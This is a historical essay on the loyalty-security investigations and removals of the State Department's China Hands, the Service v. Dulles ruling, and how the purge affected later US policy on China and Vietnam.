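The department cleared Service in 1945, 1946 and 1947. Snow's board cleared him again in 1949, but the Review Board told it to bring charges and hold a hearing. After long hearings, the department's board found on 6 October 1950 that he was neither disloyal nor a security risk. The Review Board sent the case back again because the FBI had supplied more information. On 31 July 1951 the department cleared him for the sixth time, now under the reasonable-doubt test. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted this sequence when it ruled on his dismissal.

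The Review Board then took over the case. On 13 December 1951 it announced that it had found no evidence that Service had belonged to the Communist Party or to any organisation on the attorney general's list, and it did not find him disloyal. But it found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty because of his "intentional and unauthorized disclosure" of confidential documents, which he had lent to Jaffe in 1945. Snow's board had considered the same evidence and censured Service for his indiscretion, but thought he had learned from his arrest to be far more careful than most officers. The two boards agreed about what he had done and applied the same test, so the outcome depended on which board judged him last.

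Secretary of State Acheson dismissed Service the same day, effective the next. The D.C. Circuit's *John S. Service, Appellant, v. John Foster Dulles et al., Appellees* (1956) quotes a later affidavit in which Acheson said he had read the Review Board's opinion but not the testimony, and had made no judgment of his own on the evidence. He also said he had known he was free to reject the recommendation.

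### Clubb and Melby

Clubb came home from Beijing in 1950 to run the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs. Whittaker Chambers, the former Communist who had accused Alger Hiss, remembered Clubb visiting the New York office of New Masses, a Communist magazine, in 1932. Clubb could not recall the visit, but when he got back the diaries he had left in Beijing, he found that he had written about it. The department suspended him in June 1951, and in December its board found that he was a security risk, though not disloyal.

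Clubb appealed to Acheson. The secretary then appointed someone to hear each appeal separately, a practice that John Sipes, in *Loyalty Security Appeals Board*, wanted to replace because every new appointee needed a long briefing. Acheson chose Nathaniel Davis, a former minister to Hungary, and cleared Clubb in February 1952 on Davis's recommendation. When this came out, according to TIME's *The Administration Question of Security*, Acheson said that he had read Davis's opinion very carefully but had no time to study the record. The magazine took this as another sign that he was not serious about security. Two months earlier, he had similarly accepted the board's conclusion in Service's case.

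After Clubb won his appeal, the department restored him to duty but put him in its historical research division, where he would have had no part in policy. He could see that he would not get another serious post, and he retired that same month with his pension.

John Melby, who had served in China after the war and done much of the work on the White Paper, lost his job in April 1953. The department called him a security risk because of his relationship with the playwright Lillian Hellman, whom it regarded as a Communist. The case against him did not rest on his reporting or on the White Paper, so it is weaker evidence than the other cases that the boards were punishing people for their work on China.

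### Vincent

By 1951 the department had moved Vincent away from Asian affairs, first to Switzerland and then to Tangier. Its loyalty board cleared him three times, according to TIME. The Review Board took over his case too, and in December 1952 a panel voted three to two that there was reasonable doubt about his loyalty.

The panel's reasons in Vincent's case went well beyond Service's offence. It objected to his "studied praise of Chinese Communists and equally studied criticism" of Chiang's government while American policy was to support Chiang. It also mentioned his supervision of a committee's papers and his contacts with people he had reason to believe were Communists or sympathisers. The panel had "taken into account" the McCarran subcommittee's findings about Vincent and the testimony of Louis Budenz, who said others had told him Vincent was a Communist, but it neither accepted nor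 rejected the findings or the testimony.

Acheson refused to act on the panel's finding against Vincent. In a memorandum that Truman approved on 3 January 1953, he said he could not understand how the panel had used evidence it had not accepted (Truman, 1953, *Memorandum on the Secretary of State's Recommendation*). He was much firmer in defending the reports from China, saying it had been Vincent's duty to describe where American policy was failing. Ambassador Gauss, who had reviewed and signed most of the reports, considered them accurate and objective, and General Wedemeyer had testified that his own reports on the Nationalists were just as critical. Acheson did not want American diplomats to sink to the level of those who told their governments "only what they want to hear". He accepted that contacts with Communists could matter and needed explaining, and he asked for a new panel under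 Learned Hand, a celebrated retired judge, to advise him on the whole case.

Acheson's defence of Vincent was good, and much of it would also have applied to Service's dispatches, although the Review Board had dismissed Service over the documents. Acheson cited a recent court decision that had removed any doubt about his right to overrule the Review Board, but he said in his own affidavit that he had believed he had this right in December 1951. Other circumstances had changed by January 1953. Two of the panel's five members had supported Vincent, the reports themselves were now at issue, and Acheson had less than three weeks left in office.

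His successor, John Foster Dulles, did without Hand's panel and read the record himself. In March 1953 he decided there was no reasonable doubt about Vincent's loyalty and that he was not a security risk. But he thought Vincent's reporting and advice had fallen below the standard the country needed from a senior diplomat, and let him choose between retirement and dismissal. Vincent retired on his pension. Dulles had ended Vincent's career over professional competence, which the loyalty boards had no authority to judge.

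### Davies

The department suspended Davies in June 1951, at about the same time as Clubb, but soon cleared and reinstated him. The Review Board also decided in his favour at the end of 1952. Eisenhower's order then required another review of his case. Dulles gave the dates in a statement that the Foreign Service Journal (1954) printed in full. The department's security office recommended suspending Davies on 29 December 1953, and Dulles had a list of charges sent to Davies the following month. In May five officials from outside the department formed a hearing board, which heard witnesses in June and July. On 30 August the board voted unanimously against him. Dulles agreed and dismissed him on 5 November 1954.

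Davies had a fairer hearing than Bailey. Five people testified against him under oath, and his lawyer was able to cross-examine four of them. Davies called six witnesses. But the hearing board said it had relied mainly on his "known and admitted works and acts" and on how he behaved as a witness. It found his observation of the facts, his policy advice and his attitude to existing policy below the standard for a Foreign Service officer. It also found that he had made his disagreements known "outside of privileged boundaries", though it insisted that it was defending his right to report as his conscience told him. The board and Dulles concluded that he lacked judgment, discretion and reliability, but neither found him disloyal.

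Davies had answered many of these points three days earlier in a letter from Lima, where he was still working at the embassy. He was charged with trying to get around American policy on China, and replied that the board had never established what that policy was, because it had confused Washington's formal statements with Ambassador Hurley's personal version of them. He said he had talked to American reporters under standing instructions and could not remember leaking a secret. He admitted that he had sometimes judged the Communists on too little evidence, but wrote that officers had to warn Washington before all the evidence was in. If he had waited, he argued, he would also have missed some things he got right, such as the Soviet Union's entry into the Pacific war for its own purposes.

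He also said that the government did not name all his accusers, and that he knew of one only because he happened to see the man "slinking in to testify". The government also did not tell diplomats which of their contacts it disapproved of, but an officer could find out when he read the charges against him.

The Foreign Service Journal was careful to say that Dulles must have had valid reasons for dismissing Davies, but it asked what standard the hearing board had used. The board's members were an army general and officials from agencies that dealt with defence mobilisation, communications, foreign aid and small business, and none was a diplomat. The people who did know the work had promoted Davies year after year. If the department thought him incompetent, the Foreign Service Act of 1946 already let it remove him after a hearing before the service's own board. The security order let it treat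 the same complaint as a danger to the nation, which was far more damaging to him.

The stated grounds in these cases differed, and only two cases were openly about what the officers had written. Service had lent documents, and Clubb's troubles began with a visit to a magazine. Vincent's reports counted against him with both the Review Board and Dulles. The quality of Davies's reports and advice was a large part of the official case against him. Officials could dismiss an officer without finding that he was a Communist, or even that his forecast was wrong.

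### Why a clearance was never final

A single adverse finding could end a career at once, and an employee who had been cleared could have his case reopened. Accounts of Davies's career usually count nine investigations, the last of which led to his dismissal. If, for illustration, each review carried an independent 10 per cent chance of an adverse finding, an employee would have about a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of being cleared all nine times and a 61 per cent chance of at least one adverse finding.

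The rates for ordinary employees were lower. By Snow's count, 584 people investigated under the loyalty programme had come before his panels by December 1952, and the board had failed to clear 18 of them, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, someone reviewed nine times would have about a 24 per cent chance of failing to be cleared at least once. The Review Board checked 575 of the department's decisions, sent back 19 and reversed only two. By these figures, the programme was hardly a mass purge of the State Department.

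The Loyalty Review Board took over only four of the State Department's cases to hear for itself, and it overturned the department's clearances in two of them, those of Service and Vincent. The China specialists faced much worse odds than a typical employee because people kept making new accusations against them. The reviews were not really independent, since later boards read the same files as earlier ones and might have been reassured by a series of clearances. But the standard for clearance became stricter in 1951 and again in 1953, so an officer could lose on facts that had not changed since he was first cleared.

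The Review Board's members also knew that critics thought the State Department too lenient. Snow complained that one member had said so behind closed doors, without knowing the facts, and that somebody had taken the remarks from the board's records and published them. He defended his own board's work by pointing out that only four of the 61 department employees McCarthy had named ended up ineligible for their jobs, and that his board had cleared 34 of the 61 before McCarthy made any accusations.

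### Service v. Dulles

Service went to court in 1952. While his case was pending, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Peters v. Hobby (1955) that the Review Board had never had authority to reopen clearances. John Peters was a Yale medical professor who advised the government part-time, and the board had found against him after his agency cleared him. The court ordered the finding removed from his record but could not reinstate him, because his appointment would have expired by then anyway.

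This helped Service only partly. The lower courts ordered the Civil Service Commission to strike out the finding against him but let his dismissal stand. The judges reasoned that Acheson could have used the McCarran rider to dismiss Service without charges, a hearing or an appeal, so it did not matter that he had relied on an invalid finding. The appeals court added that a dismissal under the rider did not imply that Service was disloyal or a security risk.

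On 17 June 1957 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Service. Justice John Marshall Harlan accepted that Congress had given the secretary absolute discretion over dismissals, but held that he had to follow the department's own regulations for loyalty and security cases while they were in force. Service's dismissal was invalid under either the 1949 or the 1951 version of those regulations. The 1949 version barred the secretary from dismissing an officer once the deputy under secretary had approved his clearance. The 1951 version required a decision on the whole record, and Acheson had sworn that he had not made one.

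Harlan said the court was not concerned with the merits. It did not decide whether Service's conduct in the Amerasia affair justified doubting his loyalty, or whether the government could constitutionally use secret informants against its employees. It also did not strike down the McCarran rider. A secretary could still have dismissed an officer like Service by following the department's procedures or by changing them first.

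These rulings offered Davies little help. Dulles had used a hearing board, reviewed the record and said he had reached his own decision. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court limited summary security dismissals to jobs that affected national security, but it would have been hard to argue that a senior diplomat's job did not. In any case, Davies had announced on the day of his dismissal that he would not contest it. He asked only that the government publish the whole record, and said he would let history judge him.

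### Reinstatement and clearance

Service returned to the State Department in 1957, after almost six years working for a steam-trap manufacturer in New York. The department gave him a job arranging transport. In 1959, after another hearing, it restored his security clearance, but Loy Henderson, the official who approved it, called his behaviour in the Amerasia case reprehensible. The department then sent him to run the consulate in Liverpool without the rank that normally went with the post. His performance reports were excellent, but the department never promoted him, and he retired in 1962.

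Davies stayed in Peru for some years and made furniture. In 1969 the State Department cleared him so that he could work as a consultant on an arms control study. This restored his access to secrets but not his job, and by then he was over 60. The department did not restore Melby's clearance until 1980. Clubb, who had won his appeal in 1952, taught and wrote about China. Vincent lived quietly in Massachusetts until he died in 1972, a few months after President Nixon went to Beijing.

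## What the removals changed inside the State Department

By November 1954 the four best-known China Hands had all left the State Department, though few of their colleagues lost jobs over China. The larger claim is that the removals left the department with fewer officials who knew the country, made officers write more cautiously, and made safe opinions on China a requirement for senior posts. The evidence is fairly good for the loss of specialists, patchier for the caution, and thinnest for the appointments.

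### The missing specialists

The figure usually quoted is that twenty of the twenty-two Foreign Service officers who specialised in China "were either marginalized or dismissed" between 1950 and 1953. Brown (2012) quotes this statement by the historian Hannah Gurman in a review of her book *The Dissent Papers*. Brown does not list the officers, and the figure depends heavily on counting those who were marginalized but not dismissed. Of the four best-known officers, the department had dismissed only Service by the end of 1953. The journalist E. J. Kahn drew up a different list for his book *The China Hands*, naming thirteen officers, according to ChinaFile. Neither count means that the department fired most of its China specialists.

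More often, the purge moved China specialists to posts outside Asia. Raymond Ludden, who had also reported on the wartime Communists, received written questions from the loyalty board in late 1951. Service's wife Caroline recalled in an interview with ADST that when the Supreme Court ruled for Service in 1957, Ludden called to congratulate him from Düsseldorf, where he was consul general. Fulton Freeman, one of the seven officers Hurley had named in 1945, ended his career as ambassador to Colombia and then Mexico. These were respectable careers, and the Foreign Service moves everyone around, but neither man had much chance to use his Chinese. Everett Drumright, who had been warier of the Communists, later ran the Hong Kong consulate and became ambassador to Taiwan. His case suggests that a specialist could stay in Asian work if his wartime reports contained nothing his accusers could quote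 against him.

Officers trained for other countries took over some of the China work. Marshall Green had entered the service as a Japan specialist. His memoir *Evolution of US-China Policy 1956-1973* (Green 1998), based on his diaries and papers, describes how he became Secretary Dulles's working-level officer for the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when the Communists shelled Quemoy, a group of Nationalist-held islands just off the mainland. In 1963 he returned to Washington as deputy head of the Far Eastern bureau and found that only two of its hundred or more officers worked full time on Communist China. He and his colleagues set up a new office for Communist Asia, but its four officers also had to cover North Korea, North Vietnam and Mongolia.

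The shortage was worst among policymakers. The Hong Kong consulate had some of the department's most experienced China officers, and 21 of its staff did nothing but translate and analyse Chinese newspapers, periodicals and letters. Analysts there and in Washington often predicted China's actions well. When India seized the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961, Green feared that China would take Macao. The head of his political section correctly predicted that it would not, saying that Beijing earned too much foreign exchange through Hong Kong to risk it. Time's *Diagnosing the Dragon* reported that the Washington analysts Allen Whiting and Paul Kreisberg had predicted that China's 1962 attack on India would stop short of a full invasion. Whiting also correctly called China's threat to enter the war over Kashmir in 1965 a bluff.

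The department had rebuilt much of its ability to analyse China within about ten years. It had more difficulty replacing people who had known the Communist leaders personally. Keeping Service and Davies would have helped only up to a point, because after the last American posts on the mainland closed in 1950, even the best specialist had to work from newspapers and refugees' accounts.

### What officers stopped writing

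Dispatches that officers chose not to write are hard to document, but it is easy to see why an officer might have held back. When the Loyalty Review Board heard Service's case in 1951, one of its staff asked him whether the "C-C Clique" in his reports meant the Chinese Communists. It was a right-wing faction of the Kuomintang, led by two brothers named Chen. Service tells the story in *1950s—The McCarthy Witch Hunt*, published by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. Diplomats had always written for superiors who knew the subject, but now they also had to consider how an investigator who knew nothing about it might read the same page years later.

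Early in 1954 five distinguished retired diplomats warned in a letter to the New York Times of "sinister results" for the Foreign Service. Time reported that they suggested the country might be laying the foundations of a service fit for a totalitarian government. They are better witnesses than most because they had no careers left to protect, but they were warning more than recording what serving officers had left out.

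Gurman goes further, writing in a passage Brown quotes that most Cold War diplomats produced "routine and innocuous" papers meant to deflect attention. However, she is describing several decades, and she gives a second reason for the blandness. The department grew quickly after the Second World War and added new layers of checking, which rewarded officers for following the rules. Even without fear, a report that several offices had to approve would probably be blander than one written by a single officer in Yan'an.

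A critic in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) praised Gurman's description of diplomatic reporting as a conversation between professionals, but objected to her calling Service, Davies and the others "dissenters". The China Hands had mostly been doing their ordinary work, so the fear could have spread to any officer who reported from a difficult country, since he might one day be in the same position. If they had been rebels, a cautious colleague could have felt safe doing his job quietly.

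By the early 1960s, some officers were writing frankly about China again. Green's consulate told Washington that Mao's government was floundering, that corruption was spreading and that China was not the "fearsome dragon" many Americans imagined. It estimated the 1961 grain harvest at 160 million tons, and kept that estimate when the columnist Joseph Alsop insisted the true figure was lower. In February 1963 Green and his deputy sent seven proposals for encouraging pragmatic forces inside China, and urged the government to review its restrictions on travel and trade. Nobody questioned their loyalty, though their message was easier to deliver than the China Hands' had been, because they were reporting that the Communists were failing.

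The department was less open about its old reports. According to ChinaFile's *A Shameful Tale*, by 1961 its historians had prepared a volume of the China documents for 1944, which included the record of the Americans' frank discussions with Mao in Yan'an. The Far Eastern bureau joined the Nationalist government in Taiwan in resisting publication, on the grounds that it would irreparably harm that government. The volume came out in 1967, and the one for 1946 only in 1972. Until then, people outside the government had to learn what the China Hands had written mainly from the extracts in the White Paper and whatever their accusers chose to quote.

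### Safe appointments

Walter Robertson, a Virginia banker with powerful friends in the administration and Congress, ran the Far Eastern bureau from 1953 to 1959. Green writes that Robertson's overriding interest was to uphold Chiang's position as president of all China, but also that he was kind to his staff and strongly defended the Foreign Service when many officers were still reeling from McCarthyism. All 14 ambassadors in Robertson's region were career diplomats, which no other bureau has ever matched. Robertson therefore protected the profession while making the policy clear to its members. Green disagreed with that policy but wrote acceptable speeches for Robertson, though doing so strained his conscience. He may have done it out of fear, or just because he thought he owed his chief a usable draft.

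Service recalled that nominees for high office had to disavow any wish to recognise Communist China. He was out of the department from 1951 to 1957, so he probably knew this at second hand for those years, but his account fits the 1960 presidential campaign as the historian Sean Turner describes it in *Containment and Engagement* (2008), a study of China policy under Kennedy and Johnson. Two of Kennedy's foreign policy advisers, Adlai Stevenson and Chester Bowles, had publicly favoured a more flexible policy. Nixon challenged Kennedy to disavow Stevenson's suggestion that Beijing would be more accountable inside the United Nations than outside it. The press regarded Stevenson and Bowles as the leading candidates for secretary of state, but Kennedy chose Dean Rusk, who had headed the Far Eastern bureau during the Korean War. Kennedy had other reasons for passing over both men, so the choice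 is weak evidence of a test on China. Nixon's challenge does show that he thought a candidate could lose votes because of his advisers' opinions on China.

### How a few dismissals could affect many people

Since the State Department's loyalty board cleared nearly everyone who came before it, most employees had little statistical reason to worry. A small model helps to explain why they might have become more cautious anyway. Suppose that an official has to recommend either restraint or firmness and cares only about his career. Let q(r) be the chance that restraint fails, and P(r) the penalty he expects if it does. Let q(f) and P(f) be the same quantities for firmness. He will recommend firmness when

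q(r) × P(r) > q(f) × P(f).

Suppose that, on a scale where 100 is the loss of a whole career, an official's penalty is 50 if restraint fails and 5 if firmness fails. Suppose also that restraint fails one time in ten and firmness three times in ten. His average penalty is then 0.10 × 50 = 5 for restraint and 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 for firmness, so he recommends firmness even though it fails three times as often. With these penalties, restraint would never give him a lower average, because even if firmness always failed, its average penalty would be 1.0 × 5 = 5, the same as for restraint.

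The result depends on the official's estimate of P(r), which he may base on very few cases. If he compares himself with the average employee who came before the board, he will expect about a 3 per cent chance of losing his career. P(r) is then 3, his expected penalty for restraint is 0.3, and he recommends restraint. If he thinks of Service and Davies instead, he will estimate a much higher P(r). With the other numbers unchanged, he switches to firmness once P(r) passes 15, which means he believes he would have a more than 15 per cent chance of losing his career if restraint failed.

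Some evidence from the time suggests that employees did not judge their risk by the official programme alone. The psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook and their colleagues interviewed 70 professional employees from more than a dozen federal agencies, often for several hours. They reported in *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952) that most people did not distinguish the loyalty boards from congressional hearings, speeches and private blacklists. Nearly all of them mentioned McCarthy, who had no power to dismiss anyone. One, asked whether he had seen a colleague go through an investigation, described a private firm that had asked a man to resign because his wife had been to a peace meeting. Jahoda and Cook warned that their sample was not representative. But if other employees thought the same way, a few notorious cases could have influenced them more than hundreds of unpublicised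 clearances.

The model uses invented numbers and leaves out a good deal. Many officials preferred firmness and would have recommended it without any threat. Others supported a policy out of loyalty to a president or a chief. Candour could also help a career, as it had at first for Davies, and George Kennan became famous through a long, blunt telegram from Moscow. The model also assumes that the official has to choose, but in practice he can often write something harmless and recommend nothing, as Gurman describes.

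### Modest proposals under Kennedy and Johnson

James C. Thomson, a historian of China and a former student of John Fairbank, saw how the department handled proposals to change China policy. He started as an assistant to Bowles and worked at the State Department and the White House for much of the 1960s. In Jamison's Harvard Crimson profile, *James C. Thomson*, he says he left partly because policy-makers had failed to come to grips with China. Turner draws on Thomson's 1972 study, *On the Making of U.S. China Policy, 1961–9*, and on a related article, in which Thomson wrote that senior officials considered the China specialists "exotica at best, sheer tedium at worst." He called the specialists' few victories "minuscule".

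The boldest idea in circulation was a "two Chinas" policy, under which the United States would accept one Chinese government in Beijing and another in Taiwan. Bowles argued for it in Foreign Affairs. Before the election Kennedy had privately endorsed the argument and said it might open a few minds. In May 1961 Rusk brought him a list of alternatives to the existing policy. By Rusk's account, the only one, the two men agreed that the policy did not reflect Asian realities, but Kennedy said he had no mandate for the fight that a change would cause. As Rusk was leaving, the president called after him that he did not want to read in the newspapers that the State Department was even thinking about a change. In June the department sent every American mission guidance on how to dispel rumours of a new China policy.

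Kennedy had reason to expect a fight. That summer the Senate voted 76 to 0, and the House 395 to 0, against recognising Beijing or giving it a seat in the United Nations. The public was more relaxed than Congress. In September 1954, 26 per cent of Americans told pollsters that the United States should try to improve relations with Communist China, and 59 per cent said it should not. Soon after Kennedy's inauguration, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against, although more people still opposed recognition than supported it. Robert Komer of the White House staff thought that a change in policy, if properly explained, would meet less hostility than many feared. He wrote in October that the president was still worried about a "highly vocal minority" with an emotional block on the subject.

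Smaller proposals went further, but they too tended to fail. In October 1963 Green and a young China specialist, Lindsey Grant, recommended that the government stop restricting where Americans could travel. They presented this as a worldwide change because they expected people to see an initiative on China as a softening. Averell Harriman, a senior official who had sympathised with Green's views on China, had already advised against a formal change because it would attract too much attention, and preferred to make more exceptions quietly. The department's lawyers thought issuing unrestricted passports only to approved applicants would raise constitutional questions. In December George Ball, the acting secretary, backed the full proposal enthusiastically and obtained Rusk's approval by telegram.

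Then the official responsible for Latin America pointed out at a meeting with Attorney General Robert Kennedy that the United States had agreed with its neighbours to ban travel to Cuba. The administration would not lift travel restrictions unless it could lift them everywhere, so the proposal failed without anyone at the meeting having to argue that Americans should stay out of China. An objection about Cuba could defeat the plan because Green and Grant had designed it not to look soft on Beijing. Green's bureau did get exceptions for journalists, for relatives of Americans in Chinese prisons and, in 1965, for doctors, but its plan to license sales of food and medicine to China failed.

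Roger Hilsman, the head of the bureau, changed the way officials talked about China. In San Francisco on 13 December 1963, he gave a calmer and more factual speech about Communist China than Americans were used to hearing from their government. Rusk was annoyed that Hilsman had not cleared the speech with his superiors, but the press and public liked it so much that Rusk took a similar line in February. Green, who had pressed for the new tone, became ambassador to Indonesia and then head of the Far Eastern bureau under Nixon. By the mid-1960s, an official could recommend limited restraint toward China and still have a successful career, especially if he presented it as a sign of American strength.

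Thomson himself attributed the deadlock mostly to office routine. In a 1969 essay for the Washington Monthly, he wrote that the State Department made policy largely by answering cables from its embassies. The ambassador in Taipei argued constantly for Chiang's government, but there was no ambassador in Beijing to send cables that demanded an answer. Officials with about ten different views of China therefore met, said what everybody expected them to say and went home without agreeing. Before 1966 they thought it was the wrong time to let China into the United Nations because China was strong and fierce, and afterwards because it was weak and in turmoil. He did mention that colleagues who kept asking about China became known as "Sino-centric", but this was a much milder insult than "pro-Communist" because it meant that people found them tiresome rather than suspected them of treason.

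### Korea, Taiwan and anti-communism

The main parts of the rigid policy were in place by the end of 1950, before any of the four officers lost his job. In January of that year Truman said he would give Chiang's forces on Taiwan no military aid. After North Korea attacked South Korea in June, he sent the Seventh Fleet to protect the island, and by December, with Chinese troops fighting Americans in Korea, his government had stopped all trade with China. The removals therefore cannot have caused the policy, though they may have made it harder to revise after the Korean armistice of 1953.

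The commitment to Taiwan also limited what officials could propose, apart from any fear for their careers. The United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang's government in December 1954, and the next month Congress authorised the president to defend nearby positions. During the Quemoy crisis of 1958, Dulles, despite his reputation as a hawk, telephoned Green to suggest that the United Nations might supervise a ceasefire and neutralise the islands. Green, a career diplomat, was less flexible than Dulles, but the reasons he gave did not concern his own job. He opposed the idea because Beijing and Taipei would both reject it, and because the strain with Taipei might help Beijing win China's seat in the United Nations.

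Many senior officials were also sincere anti-communists. Robertson, for example, supported Chiang out of conviction rather than fear. But conviction does not fully explain why policy toward China was so much more rigid than policy toward the Soviet Union. Washington opposed Stalin just as strongly and still kept an embassy in Moscow, and Thomson wrote that even in the worst years the ambassador there prodded the department into thinking. Most of the Soviet specialists also kept their jobs, which may have helped. But because the United States had no embassy in Beijing, comparing the two policies cannot show how much of the difference came from losing the China specialists and how much from having no post there.

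Beijing was not looking for a settlement either. In 1959 Washington cleared 25 journalists to visit the mainland, and China refused them all visas. In 1962 Washington offered to consider selling grain to China and received no reply. Green blames the failure of his own proposals chiefly on events in Asia, including Vietnam and Mao's turn toward the Cultural Revolution. Turner likewise considers China's attitude the most important obstacle of the decade, but he does not think it explains Kennedy's decision in 1961. He argues that domestic political risk held Kennedy back, since Kennedy had known about Chinese hostility before he took office and had still been willing to consider a change.

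This was a politician's fear of Congress and the press, and he would have had reason for it even if the department had kept all its China specialists. The removals could have affected him indirectly, by leaving fewer people with the standing to press for a change. Some officials pressed for it anyway. Crean (2017) describes how mid-level officials, and later their superiors, worked to change first the assumptions behind the policy and then the policy itself, until Nixon could go to Beijing in 1972 to public applause.

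## How fear of another lost China shaped decisions on Vietnam

While officials in Washington argued over passports and grain sales to China, the United States was going to war in Vietnam, on China's southern border. People who think the purge did lasting damage usually make two claims about this war. The first is that the removals left nobody in the government who could have warned against it. The second is that presidents doubted they could win but kept fighting because they feared being blamed for a second "loss of China". The evidence for these claims partly conflicts, because the more warnings the president received, the less the absence of experts can explain and the more his fears matter.

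Communist-led forces under Ho Chi Minh ended French rule in Vietnam in 1954. An international conference then divided the country, leaving Ho in control of the north, and the United States supported an anti-Communist government under Ngo Dinh Diem in the south. By 1961 Communist guerrillas, whom Americans called the Viet Cong, were gaining control of much of the southern countryside. President Kennedy raised the number of American military advisers from 685 to about 9,000 by the end of 1962, according to Selverstone's *The Kennedy Vietnam Tapes*. In November 1963 South Vietnamese generals, with American encouragement, overthrew Diem and killed him. Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy three weeks later. He began sustained bombing of North Vietnam early in 1965, and that July he committed the United States to a large ground war.

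### The missing experts

James Thomson blamed the deadlock over China mostly on office routine, but he gave the purge a larger role in his account of Vietnam. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an essay for The Atlantic, Thomson (1968) called the legacy of the 1950s a "first and central ingredient" in the decisions he had watched. The Far Eastern bureau had lost its best China experts, he wrote, and almost nobody tried to bring them back when Averell Harriman reorganised it under Kennedy. Diplomats in Saigon remembered the fate of colleagues who had reported frankly from China, so they held back when describing the Viet Cong's strengths and Diem's weaknesses.

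Thomson had worked in government in Washington, but he had spent only three days in Saigon, and he gives no example of an officer softening a dispatch for fear of an investigation. He also gives other reasons for the poor reporting. One, unrelated to McCarthy, was that the State Department had at first treated its Saigon embassy as an adjunct of the one in Paris. From 1954 it staffed the embassy largely with French-speakers who knew Europe and could talk to educated people in the cities but not to peasants. Frederick Nolting, the ambassador until 1963, refused to sign candid cables. Later, as Vietnam became more urgent, senior officials stopped consulting the specialists, who were mostly pessimistic, and relied on energetic "can-do guys" instead. Thomson also lists inertia, wishful thinking, the reluctance of proud men to admit a mistake, and exhaustion, which he thought was the most underrated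 factor.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, blamed the purge more directly in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995). He wrote that Kennedy could consult diplomats who had known the Soviet leaders for years, but that no senior official knew Southeast Asia that well, largely because the purge had removed Davies, Service and Vincent. He thought that without such people he had mistaken China's warlike language for a plan to dominate the region and had badly underrated the nationalism in Ho Chi Minh's movement. McNamara was admitting serious errors of his own, which makes him more believable, but he was writing thirty years later and his explanation shifts some of the blame to McCarthy. The three men were experts on China, so they could have helped him understand Beijing more than Ho.

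Neither Thomson's argument nor McNamara's fits easily with the number of warnings that reached the White House. In December 1962 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate and a former teacher of Asian history, told Kennedy that South Vietnam was no better off than ten years earlier. In September 1963 the diplomat Joseph Mendenhall and General Victor Krulak returned from the same mission, Mendenhall with bad news about the cities and Krulak with reports of progress in the countryside. Selverstone quotes Kennedy as saying they were "probably both right." In June 1964 the CIA doubted that the fall of South Vietnam would inevitably spread communism across the region.

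George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the most persistent critic. At the end of June 1965, Johnson was close to raising American troop strength from 70,000 to more than 200,000. In a memorandum described in the Pentagon's secret history of the war (Famous Trials, *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*), Ball warned his colleagues that the country was on the brink of a military and political disaster, and that neither heavier bombing nor more troops was likely to prevent it. Even McNamara, who favoured sending the troops, gave the president three courses in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, the first of which was to "cut our losses and withdraw". Ball was still objecting early the next year, when his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* opposed bombing North Vietnam's energy supplies. He thought the bombing would do little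 to weaken the Viet Cong.

Thomson knew about Ball's warnings and wrote that they failed because officials had tamed the doubters by making them feel at home. They encouraged Ball to act as the in-house devil's advocate. He made his case, the others felt that they had given restraint a fair hearing, and the escalation went on. More junior doubters kept quiet to protect their "effectiveness", the reputation that got them into meetings.

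This account convincingly explains how a government can hear a warning and ignore it, but it weakens the argument that the missing experts mattered, because Service or Davies might well have been heard politely and ignored too. They would have had more authority on Asia than Ball, a lawyer who knew Europe best. Their absence probably mattered more in the 1950s and in 1961, when the United States was committing itself to Vietnam and few senior officials distinguished Hanoi's aims from those of Beijing and Moscow. Thomson says policy-makers began to accept that China and the Soviet Union had split only in early 1962, although outside analysts had predicted and reported it much earlier.

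Officials had reasons other than fear of an investigation to send optimistic cables. In the spring of 1965 the American mission in Saigon drafted a gloomy assessment, and Ambassador Maxwell Taylor cut the worst news before sending it. Taylor was a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so nobody was likely to accuse him of being soft. The CIA's officers in Saigon sent the full text to their own headquarters.

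### What the presidents said on tape

Johnson therefore knew that the war might well go badly. The best evidence of what he feared about withdrawing comes from the conversations he and Kennedy each secretly recorded. The tapes preserve their exact words from before anyone knew how the war would end, although a president on the telephone often tries to persuade or flatter the other person.

Johnson compared Vietnam with China most plainly in the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and John Knight on 3 February 1964*. He told Knight, a newspaper owner, that the United States could run, fight, or agree to neutralise Vietnam. If it ran, he said, what people had said about China "would just be warming up compared to what they'd say now." He said Richard Nixon and Barry Goldwater, both possible opponents in that year's election, were already attacking him over Vietnam. Johnson wanted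 the support of Knight's papers, but this was hardly what Knight wanted to hear, as he had just said he never thought the United States belonged in Vietnam.

Johnson's call to Senator Richard Russell on 27 May 1964 is much more famous. Russell, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Armed Services Committee and had been Johnson's mentor in the Senate. In the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, Russell says Vietnam is not important "a damn bit" and that sending troops would lead to a war with China. He suggests putting someone in power in Saigon who would ask the Americans to leave. Johnson then says, "they'd impeach a President, though, that'd run out, wouldn't they?" The Los Angeles Times' *LBJ's Viet Words Return to Haunt Him* uses this line to show that Johnson feared Congress would turn against him if he withdrew.

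Russell answered, "No, sir, I don't think they would." Johnson talked over him, saying that nearly everyone he spoke to, including all the Republicans, told him to go in. Russell did not think leaving would be easy, and had said earlier in the call that Americans would understand going in more readily than getting out. The call is good evidence that Johnson feared punishment for withdrawing, and that an experienced senator thought he was exaggerating the risk. It is weaker evidence that Johnson was thinking of China, because neither man mentioned the events of 1949.

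Two weeks later Russell was less reassuring. In the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 11 June 1964*, Johnson repeats a warning from A. W. Moursund, a Texas friend, that voters will "forgive you for everything except being weak." Russell replies that there is a lot in that. In the same call Johnson complains about leaks from the State Department and says it is "infiltrated" worse than MacArthur had said, almost certainly meaning McCarthy. He was using the accusers' language to vent, not to accuse anyone of treason.

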